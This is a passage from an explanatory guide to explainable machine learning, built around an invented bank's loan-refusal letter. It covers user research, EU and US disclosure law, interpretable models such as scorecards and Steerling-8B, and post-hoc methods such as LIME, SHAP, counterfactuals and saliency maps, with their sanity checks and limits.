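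This shows how a written requirement can help designers catch a bad explanation early, although the procedure's inventors ran the trial themselves and did not compare the procedure with another. The revised design also has a weakness, because changing a feature changes the model's prediction but may not change the patient's health. The loan letter would not share this weakness, because the applicant cares about the prediction itself, which the bank uses to decide whether to lend.

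### When asking is not enough

Interviews may fail when people have never used anything like the system. Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust it. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups.

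The team then gave three clinicians a working version with no explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked anything. For the second, it again predicted 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves by replaying a ten-second passage until they all saw the same signs.

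The developers built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could go back to the passages where it was high and judge for themselves. When the model gave the eighth infant a 76% risk and the clinicians thought the risk was low, they watched the video again and did a further assessment. They still saw no clear signs, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The developers had expected to need technical explanations of how the model worked, and one admitted that they had attributed their own wishes to the users.

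The graph fitted how the clinicians already worked, and the developers would probably not have thought of it without watching them. But it shows when the predicted risk was high, not what in the video made it high. Clinicians who replayed one passage noticed a clenched fist, which may or may not have affected the prediction. The study can't establish whether the graph improves decisions, because it covered only nine infants and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on further treatment.

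Sporsem and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which interviews were the most efficient way to learn what explanations people need. That comparison included focus groups and surveys but not observation, so the two results are compatible. For the loan model, interviews may be enough for applicants, who know what being refused a loan is like, but a designer should sit with the officers while they work through real files.

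### Using people's own reasoning

The fourth step, learning how people think the system works, overlaps with learning how they would do its job themselves. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) bases a six-step method on how people would do the job, and tries it on fake product reviews. The researchers began with a classifier, then interviewed ten people, who judged real and fake reviews while thinking aloud. These people trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or promotional ones. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained the result in the same terms. They then chose the explanation's goals, adapted its wording for shoppers and tested it.

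In the test, 166 people compared these written explanations with word highlighting for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The ratings of satisfaction, understanding and trust were so closely correlated that they probably reflect one overall preference.

That strong preference doesn't show that the method produces good explanations. Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness or what people did with the explanations. The highlighted words came from a different classifier. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether an explanation would persuade people of a wrong answer. People's cues can also be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the session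 that they don't have to be. An explanation written to match that belief would have sounded convincing and reinforced the mistake.

A designer at the bank should therefore use people's reasoning to choose an explanation's wording and order, but take the reasons from the model. If officers believe a steady job outweighs everything else but the model gives it little weight, the designer has to make the model's low weighting clear in the explanation.

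### Wanting an explanation and using it

People also say they want more explanation than they would take the trouble to read. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. For each question in a survey based on the question bank, most or all of them either knew the answer or were curious about it. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said they wouldn't go far out of their way. One preferred not to know because it would "ruin the mystique".

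All 20 did want information they could use. Eight asked for the app to show how confident it was, and others wanted to know when each bird could be heard in a recording. When Kim and colleagues showed them mock-up explanations, 14 said they would use them to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app.

These are stated intentions. Nobody recorded whether people opened an explanation in the field, and a birdwatcher has less at stake than someone who needs a loan. Still, a designer who shows people a list of possible questions and asks which interest them should expect to hear "all of them". Asking what they would do with each answer, as the hospital team did, is a better way to decide what to put on the first page. Finding out whether explanations then improve people's decisions requires separate experiments.

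### What the law requires

The law requires some explanations, however few people read them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disputed how much that required until a case arose in Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although the customer's credit score was good.

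The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, which must enable them to understand and challenge it. According to the Data Protection Hub's note on the judgment, the company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. Trade secrets can be examined in closed proceedings.

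Article 15 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply when a bank has an officer sign every refusal. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Officers who nearly always follow the score may therefore not count as making the decision.

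Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on enforcement, so the postponement may not cover it. As of December 2026, a bank would be safer preparing to answer requests for explanations than counting on the later date.

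In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, usually no more than four. Telling them that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. A notice listing "missed payments" and "debts too high" could satisfy this rule without stating how far the debts would have to fall. The European standard is closer to the fifth step above, because it concerns what the applicant can do with the explanation.

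### Conflicting interests

No procedure for finding out what people need will remove the conflicts between those needs. The IBM designers whom Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed had to weigh explanations against protecting proprietary data and avoiding legal or marketing trouble. One said doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted, and every added explanation interrupted it. Similarly, in the loan office, a regulator may want officers to record why they followed each score, while the officers want to clear the queue.

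Applicants' interests can conflict with one another too. Someone who asks why a neighbour got a loan is asking about the neighbour's finances, which the bank has to keep private. The bank could instead compare the applicant with an invented person whose record the applicant describes. The bank also has good reason to worry that applicants will game the model. If moving a debt to a relative's name raises the score without making repayment more likely, publishing this will make the model worse at predicting repayment. But this is also a reason to fix the model, and it shouldn't excuse withholding the main reasons for a refusal.

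Suresh and colleagues recommend designing with the people affected as well as for them. This would reveal such conflicts early but wouldn't settle them, because the bank still makes the final choice. The law sets a minimum. When the bank turns down a request for more than that, the specification should record who made the request and why the bank refused, so that a regulator can disagree with the decision.

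### A specification for the applicant

The five steps might produce the following page for the invented bank. The questions are guesses that the bank would have to confirm by interviewing refused applicants.

- Reader: a refused applicant who knows their own finances but not how the bank scores them.
- Decision: whether to dispute the refusal, reapply later or try another lender.
- Questions: Why did you refuse me? Are your facts right? What would change the answer? Whom can I talk to?
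- Likely misunderstanding: that any missed payment rules out a loan.
- Reasons to give first: the application scored 0.42 and the bank lends at 0.50. Two missed payments and debts at 45% of income lowered the score the most.
- Change to suggest: with debts at 20% of income and everything else the same, the score would have been above 0.50. This is not a promise, because the model and the applicant's other circumstances may change.
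- Available on request: every feature the model used, including the postcode if it is one, and a comparison with an invented applicant of the reader's choosing.
- Way to dispute: the name and telephone number of an officer who can correct the record and reverse the decision.
- Leave out: reasons that did not affect the score, advice nobody could follow, and other customers' data.
- The letter fails if, after one reading, people with no banking experience cannot name both reasons, identify the change that would have altered the result, and explain how to report an error.

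## Building a model that people can follow

The bank's refusal letter would be easiest to write if its model were simple enough that the letter could give the calculation itself as the reasons.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) sets three conditions for a model that people can follow. First, each concept in the model must match what the user means by the word, so that "steady income" picks out the same customers for the model as for the user. Second, the concepts must fully determine the output, so that nothing hidden from the user can influence it. Third, the rules that combine the concepts must be small enough to reason about. Nobody can follow a rule with a thousand conditions, even if each condition is clear.

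### Scorecards and rule lists

A scorecard takes a few yes-or-no facts, awards points for each and compares the total with a cut-off. An invented card for the bank might look like this:

| Item | Points available | The applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 3 | 3 |
| Debts under 40% of income | 2 | 0 (debts are at 45%) |
| No missed payments | 2 | 0 (two missed) |
| Total, with approval at 5 | 7 | 3 |

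The applicant is two points short, and either missing item would be enough for approval. The loan officer can tell them exactly how far their debts have to fall. The card also shows that the neighbour reaches 5 despite two missed payments because they have a steady income and debts at 20%.

Three of the eight possible combinations of answers reach 5, and all three include a steady income. The bank could therefore replace the card with a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a line applies:

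1. If the income is not steady, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debts are under 40% of income, approve.
3. Otherwise, if there are no missed payments, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The two forms always give the same answer, but the list makes it easier to see that someone with low debts, a spotless record and an irregular income can never get a loan. A regulator could discover this without reading any applications.

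To fit a scorecard or a rule list, a program searches for the version that minimises

*share of past loans misjudged + penalty × number of items or rules.*

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per item. A three-item card that misjudges 15% of past loans has a total of 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. If a fourth item, such as two years at the same address, cuts the errors to 14.5%, the total rises to 0.145 + 0.04 = 0.185, so the program leaves the item out. A higher penalty gives a shorter card.

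The search is hard because each item is either on the card or off it, so the program can't adjust the choice gradually. Forty candidate items give 9,880 possible sets of three and about 848 million sets of ten, before anyone has assigned points. Programs make the search manageable by discarding whole groups of cards once it is certain that none can beat the best card found so far.

Cut-offs are crude, though. A customer whose debts are 39% of income earns two points and one whose debts are 41% earns none, although the two are about equally likely to repay.

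### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give its general form:

*F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …*

Here f₀ is a starting value, and each other f is a curve that turns one feature into an amount to add or subtract. For the loan, f₀ might be the average score of 0.70. If the debt curve stands at −0.12 for debts at 45% of income, the payment curve stands at −0.16 for two missed payments, and everything else is average, the applicant scores 0.70 − 0.12 − 0.16 = 0.42. (For yes-or-no outcomes, designers usually pass the sum through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so real contributions don't add up quite so neatly.)

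The traditional way to fit the curves is called backfitting. The program starts with flat curves, then takes one feature and fits a smooth curve to what the other curves don't account for. It does the same for each remaining feature in turn, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Newer methods build each curve from many small corrections, or use a small neural network for each feature.

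The user sees one graph per feature. The applicant can see how lower debts would change the score, and a developer who notices that the income curve dips at high incomes can check whether the records are wrong.

A plain sum can't make missed payments count for more when debts are high. Designers can add a term for a pair of features, which people read as a coloured map instead of a curve. But 40 features have 780 pairs, and a model that used all of them would be too large to follow, even though every map was readable.

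### Prototypes

A prototype model predicts by comparing a new case with typical ones. In training, it learns a small set of these typical cases, called prototypes, and a weight for each. It then measures the new case's similarity to every prototype, multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight and adds up the results. The user sees the closest prototypes, which suits people who already reason from cases, as loan officers often do.

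The weak point of a prototype model is its measure of similarity. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that their record is 80% similar to that of a typical customer who defaulted. The applicant will compare the two records and notice the debts and missed payments, but the score may depend mostly on the postcode. If the score is a short sum over named features, the bank can show how much each feature contributes. For pictures and text, a neural network usually computes the score from hundreds of unnamed learned numbers, so people can't tell in what respect two cases are similar. To protect customers' privacy, the bank would also have to invent its prototypes or blend several customers into each one.

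### Concept bottlenecks

Somebody has to decide what counts as a "steady income" before the scorecard can award three points for it. If a neural network does this from bank statements, the whole system is a concept bottleneck, in which the input is used to predict named concepts and the output is calculated from those concepts alone. Training needs examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcomes, and penalises errors in either. The user sees each concept's value and its effect on the result. An officer who knows that an income is steady can correct the value and see how the output changes.

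Basing predictions on named concepts gives people a readable last step, but the network that assigns the concepts stays opaque. The concept values can also carry hidden information, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network scores "steady income" at 0.84 for people in most of the city and at 0.81 for people in one postcode. An officer would read both values as "steady", but the last step could use the difference to lower final scores in that postcode. Training encourages leakage if it rewards the network for any concept value that improves the final prediction. Developers can instead train the two steps separately, so that the last step learns only from correct concept labels.

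A strict bottleneck may also discard useful information that none of its concepts capture. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid designs that pass this information through a side channel. The output then depends partly on unnamed information, which violates the condition that the concepts alone must determine the output.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has built a hybrid of this kind on a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. It writes by filling in blanks, in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Just before the output, a concept layer splits the network's internal state into three parts:

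| Part | Number of concepts | What training pushes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 33,732 | Topics and styles labelled in the training text |
| Unnamed concepts | 101,196 | What remains after subtracting the named concepts |
| Residual | None | Whatever both sets miss |

The step after this layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each candidate token is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token. A user can also turn a concept up or down and see how the text changes.

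No suitable library of concepts existed, so the team made one. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. A program sorted these tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the concepts, and another model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with them.

Anything the library lacks has to go through the unnamed concepts or the residual. Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the output scores, measured by the size of their contributions, and 89.3% after the model was trained to follow instructions. Suppose a token scores 8, with 5 from named concepts, 2.2 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the residual. The concept layer's share is 90%, and it would still be 90% if the named concepts supplied 2.2 and the unnamed ones 5, although a reader would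 learn much less from the names.

The team kept the residual because removing it from a smaller test model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Training discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but only linear overlap, and the measured overlap nearly doubled during the instruction training. Some of what a name describes may therefore also influence the output through the unnamed part.

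The 32 layers before the concept layer are as opaque as those of other language models, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model. If a bank used Steerling to write about an application, an officer might learn that a "credit risk" concept had raised the score of a word, but not how the network had arrived at that concept. Steerling can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but this has the same weakness as prototypes. A separate network translates the output before the comparison, and the team doesn't claim that the retrieved passages caused the output.

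The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and about 4% in one with eight billion, and is projected to make up under 1% in the largest models. The share falls because the layer grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest of the model grows with the width squared times the number of layers. These figures assume that the number of concepts stays fixed, but the team hopes to reach millions. They also leave out the work of labelling the training text.

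To test whether the layer harms performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly changed how fast prediction error fell as computing power grew, but they found no performance penalty that increased with model size. This experiment is better evidence of the layer's effect than the comparison with other companies' models, which differ from Steerling in many other ways.

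In that comparison, the base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling's score is about 10% below that mean, but the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The version that follows instructions, which most people would use, averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% below the mean of 45.4% for five similar models. The team attributes the base model's weak mathematics and coding partly to training data that contained little of either, so the concept layer may not be responsible for the whole gap.

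The team tested in two stages whether people understand the concepts. First, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. Without seeing the concept's name, they wrote one of their own and rated how clearly the words formed a single idea. Of these ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% were 1 or 2. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

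The names evidently describe the word lists well. But the lists came from the labelled training text, so the study didn't test whether a concept inside Steerling does what its name suggests, or whether knowing the active concepts helps anyone predict the output. Turning concepts up comes closer to testing whether they do what their names suggest. In an early version, roughly a third of the concepts the team tried didn't respond at any strength. After extra training, the average effect was stronger. Another language model rated the presence of the chosen concept at 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.03 for the early version's ordinary output.

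### What people did with a clear model

Two older studies tested something simpler, namely whether people benefit from seeing the weights of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. They were randomly assigned to five groups:

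| Group | Features in the model | Weights visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, small | 2 | Yes |
| Clear, large | 8 | Yes |
| Black box, small | 2 | No |
| Black box, large | 8 | No |
| No model | None | Not applicable |

Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models gave identical rounded predictions, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the model was presented. After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

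People with the clear two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct the two large errors than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had overloaded people, so that they overlooked the unusual apartments. The other experiments fit this explanation. When a note pointed out the odd layouts, the difference in correcting errors nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In a later, unplanned analysis, people with the clear eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output,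 following it and estimating prices.

The participants were members of the public who received a flat $2.50 however well they did. A loan officer who used the same three-item card every day might have attention to spare for an odd application. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that officers who can add up the card will notice when it is wrong. The bank could print a warning when an application is unlike past ones.

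*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) found that people may not even learn to predict a linear model. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake by adding up a weight for each word. It was right 87.8% of the time, whereas people manage about 60%. The 173 participants, split into seven groups of about 25, guessed how the model would classify a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience it described. One group saw the words highlighted according to their weights after each guess in the practice rounds, but nobody saw these highlights in the test rounds.

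Participants guessed 53.1% of the linear model's verdicts correctly without the highlights and 54.5% with them, barely better than chance. The highlights did help people edit. In practice rounds, participants with highlights lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 percentage points, against 8.0 for those without. In test rounds, the reductions were 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this smaller difference significant, but the 95% confidence interval they report for it includes zero.

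The highlights were never on the screen when people guessed, so the experiment measured what they remembered. A person with the full list of weights and a calculator could have worked out every verdict, but nobody reads reviews that way. The loan card and the review model both add up weights, but only the card has few enough to remember.

The explanation that helped most was for an opaque model, BERT, a neural network that had learned the same task and that some participants worked with. Arora's team trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed one group the linear model's highlights and the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict in it. In test rounds, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had seen no explanation, but was no better at guessing BERT's verdicts.

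## Explaining an opaque model after training

Arora's team explained BERT by training a simple model to imitate it on every review. A bank with an opaque credit model usually has to explain one score at a time, and can choose from five main kinds of method.

| Method | What it produces | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few features | Which features does the score respond to near this application? |
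| SHAP | A number for every feature | How do the features account for the gap between this score and a baseline? |
| Counterfactual search | An altered application | What small change would have led to approval? |
| Similar examples | A few past cases | Which past customers resemble this one, or influenced its score? |
| Heatmap | A coloured copy of a picture | Which parts of the picture does the output depend on? |

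### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define a LIME explanation as the simple model *g* that best imitates the opaque model *f* around one input *x*:

*explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)*

*G* is a set of simple models, usually linear ones, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. *L* is the imitation error, which counts most heavily close to *x*:

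*L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)*

Here *z* is an altered copy of the input, *z′* is a simplified description of that copy, *D* is a measure of distance, and σ sets how far "near" extends. For the refused loan, the procedure is:

1. Make several thousand copies of the application, changing some of the facts in each.
2. Run the bank's model on every copy and record the scores.
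3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. A copy at a distance of half σ gets a weight of 0.78, and one at twice σ gets 0.02.
4. Pick a handful of features, fit a linear model to the weighted scores, and report its weights.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. That figure gave no sign of a problem, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

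LIME fits its weights to cases near the one being explained, but people often read them as rules that hold everywhere. A weight for debts that fits applicants who owe about 45% of their income may be wrong for those who owe 10%. If the score bends sharply even close to the applicant, no linear model will fit well, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. LIME's simplified description of the input can also leave out what matters. For a picture, LIME greys out patches, which can't show that a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

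### SHAP and the choice of baseline

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected score, and averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of a set *F*, the result is its Shapley value:

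*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v(S)* is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the bank's opaque model depends on only two features, debts and missed payments. The expected score is 0.70 for someone who knows neither, 0.55 for someone who knows only the debts, 0.60 for someone who knows only the missed payments, and 0.42 for someone who knows both.

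| Order | Effect of debts | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 | 0.42 − 0.55 = −0.13 |
| Missed payments first | 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.165 | −0.115 |

The two averages add up to −0.28, the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.42. In the additive model of the previous section, the order made no difference. Here, each feature lowers the score by an extra 0.03 if the other is already known, and SHAP splits that extra equally between the two features.

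Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the values sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. They also showed that LIME yields Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting and no complexity penalty. An exact calculation for 40 features would require evaluating more than a trillion sets of features, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of those sets.

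The program can treat a feature as unknown in two common ways. It can average the model's predictions over applicants who share the known features, but then the postcode may receive a large value even if the model ignores it, because the postcode helps predict an applicant's debts. Or it can fill in the unknown features with values from other applicants chosen at random, which creates implausible people, such as a student with a pensioner's income.

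The numbers also depend on the baseline, which corresponds to the foil in a contrastive question. Suppose the neighbour, with debts at 20% and two missed payments, scores 0.62, and the applicant two years ago, with debts at 45% and no missed payments, scores 0.57.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Debts | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.70 | −0.165 | −0.115 | −0.28 |
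| The neighbour | 0.62 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| The applicant two years ago | 0.57 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

All three rows are correct for the same model and the same refusal, so a bank that reports SHAP values has to state the baseline.

The most common mistake is to treat an attribution as advice, for example by assuming that a value of −0.165 for debts means paying them down would add 0.165. Cutting debts to 20% would add 0.20, but cutting them to 44% might add almost nothing.

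### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, for instance that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have got them the loan. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input *x′*:

*minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

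The target score *y′* is 0.50 for the loan. The first term is a penalty for missing the target and the second is a penalty for moving far from the real application. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by

*d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ*

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values for feature *k* from the median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few features.

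Suppose the score reaches 0.50 when debts fall by 10 percentage points, to 35% of income, and the MAD for debts is also 10 points. The distance for that change is 10/10 = 1. If most applicants have missed no payments, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The designer might instead count each missed payment as 1, so that removing both gives a distance of 2. The search would then return the change in debts, which has the smaller distance. If the MAD for debts were 4 points, the same change would have a distance of 2.5, and the search would return the change in missed payments even though the model is the same.

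Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. With a plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling each feature by its spread removed these absurd answers. In the final version, the explanation for two Black students was that their predicted score would have been average if their test scores had been higher and they had been white.

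That result exposed the model's dependence on race, but a counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that a model ignores it, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the advice about debts that the postcode is irrelevant. Applicants may also think that the altered application is the only way to get a loan, or that it guarantees one. The search assumes that every other feature stays the same, but someone who pays off a debt from savings has less in savings.

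### Similar examples and heatmaps

The simplest way to explain a score with examples is to list the past customers whose records are closest to the applicant's. As with prototypes, readers may misjudge which similarities matter to the model, but here the model computes the score without looking up these customers.

Data attribution estimates which training records influenced a model's output. The direct test is to retrain the model without those records and see whether the output changes, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Only 2% of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed dealt with data attribution.

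Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, mostly explain image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the main kinds. The basic kind colours each pixel by the gradient, which is how fast the score for a class changes with small changes to that pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline, often a black image, to the real picture. Like SHAP values, its values sum to the difference in score between the baseline and the real picture. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, so it marks broad regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, which produces crisp maps.

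A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model is sensitive to, but not what it detected there. If a bank used an image model to check payslips, a bright patch over the top corner could mean that the model had detected the salary or the employer's logo.

### Checks to run before any user sees the output

The designer should first confirm that the explanation depends on the model at all. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, only 13 of the 34 respondents had used any sanity checks.

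Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmaps. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

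The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorise their training pictures, and some of the heatmaps still looked plausible. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced similar images. People who judge a heatmap by whether it outlines the right object may therefore be assessing what is in the photograph rather than how the model works.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does not show which saliency methods are good in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the checks depends on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified test. A designer should run the checks on their own model and data instead of relying on a published list of passes and failures.

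Removing features tests whether the explanation picked the right ones. The designer replaces the top-ranked features with neutral values, then repeats the test with an equal number of randomly chosen features. If the explanation is faithful, the first replacement should change the output more. The test can mislead because a picture full of grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, which may itself affect the output. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem in Steerling-8B, which learned in training to handle blanked-out words. The test can also mislead when features are correlated. If the bank's model uses both income and the ratio of debts to income, neutralising one may barely move the score because the other carries much of the same information.

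Repeating a LIME run shows how much of its explanation is due to chance, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this as a source of uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how explanations change when designers group numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's output changed no more than it did when the researchers reran it unchanged. With three bins, SHAP's values typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but never those at the top. This suggests that a letter naming the two main reasons for a decision is safer than one ranking ten.

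The designer should compare explanations from at least two methods, using the same baseline for any that need one. Agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, since the methods may share a flaw. If the explanations conflict on a specific claim, such as whether lower debts would raise an applicant's score, the designer can test it by lowering the debts in the input and rerunning the model.

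### Disagreement and deception

By the early 2020s, researchers and practitioners had noticed that different methods often gave different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named the problem and reported that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *Viewpoint*, observe that applications in fields such as healthcare and education still tend to rely on a single method, so their users never learn that another would have given a different explanation.

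Some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces much of it to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline and how the method alters the input. The three rows of SHAP values above would seem to conflict if the reader didn't know that they had different baselines. Other disagreement comes from differences between the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of different types can make the same predictions and still receive different SHAP values.

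People can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a biased model for which both methods give innocent-looking explanations. This is possible because both methods probe the model with artificial inputs, on which it may behave differently than on real ones. A regulator who suspects a bank of bias should therefore examine its decisions on real applications as well as the explanations it supplies.

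### What the impossibility results prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

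A model that uses only debts shows why completeness causes trouble. If the applicant scores 0.42 and the average is 0.70, every complete method has to attribute the whole difference, −0.28, to debts. Suppose the score falls steadily as debts rise in one such model, while a second model has the same average and the same score at 45% but its score rises with debts between 40% and 50%. Debts get the same attribution in both models, even though the applicant needs opposite advice.

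The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution alone whether a model behaves in way A or way B near the input. Sensitivity is the share of B cases the user catches, specificity is the share of A cases the user correctly leaves alone, and both refer to the worst case over all the models considered. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

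which is no better than random guessing. A user who can guarantee catching B 80% of the time can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 80%.

The result needs three conditions besides completeness and linearity:

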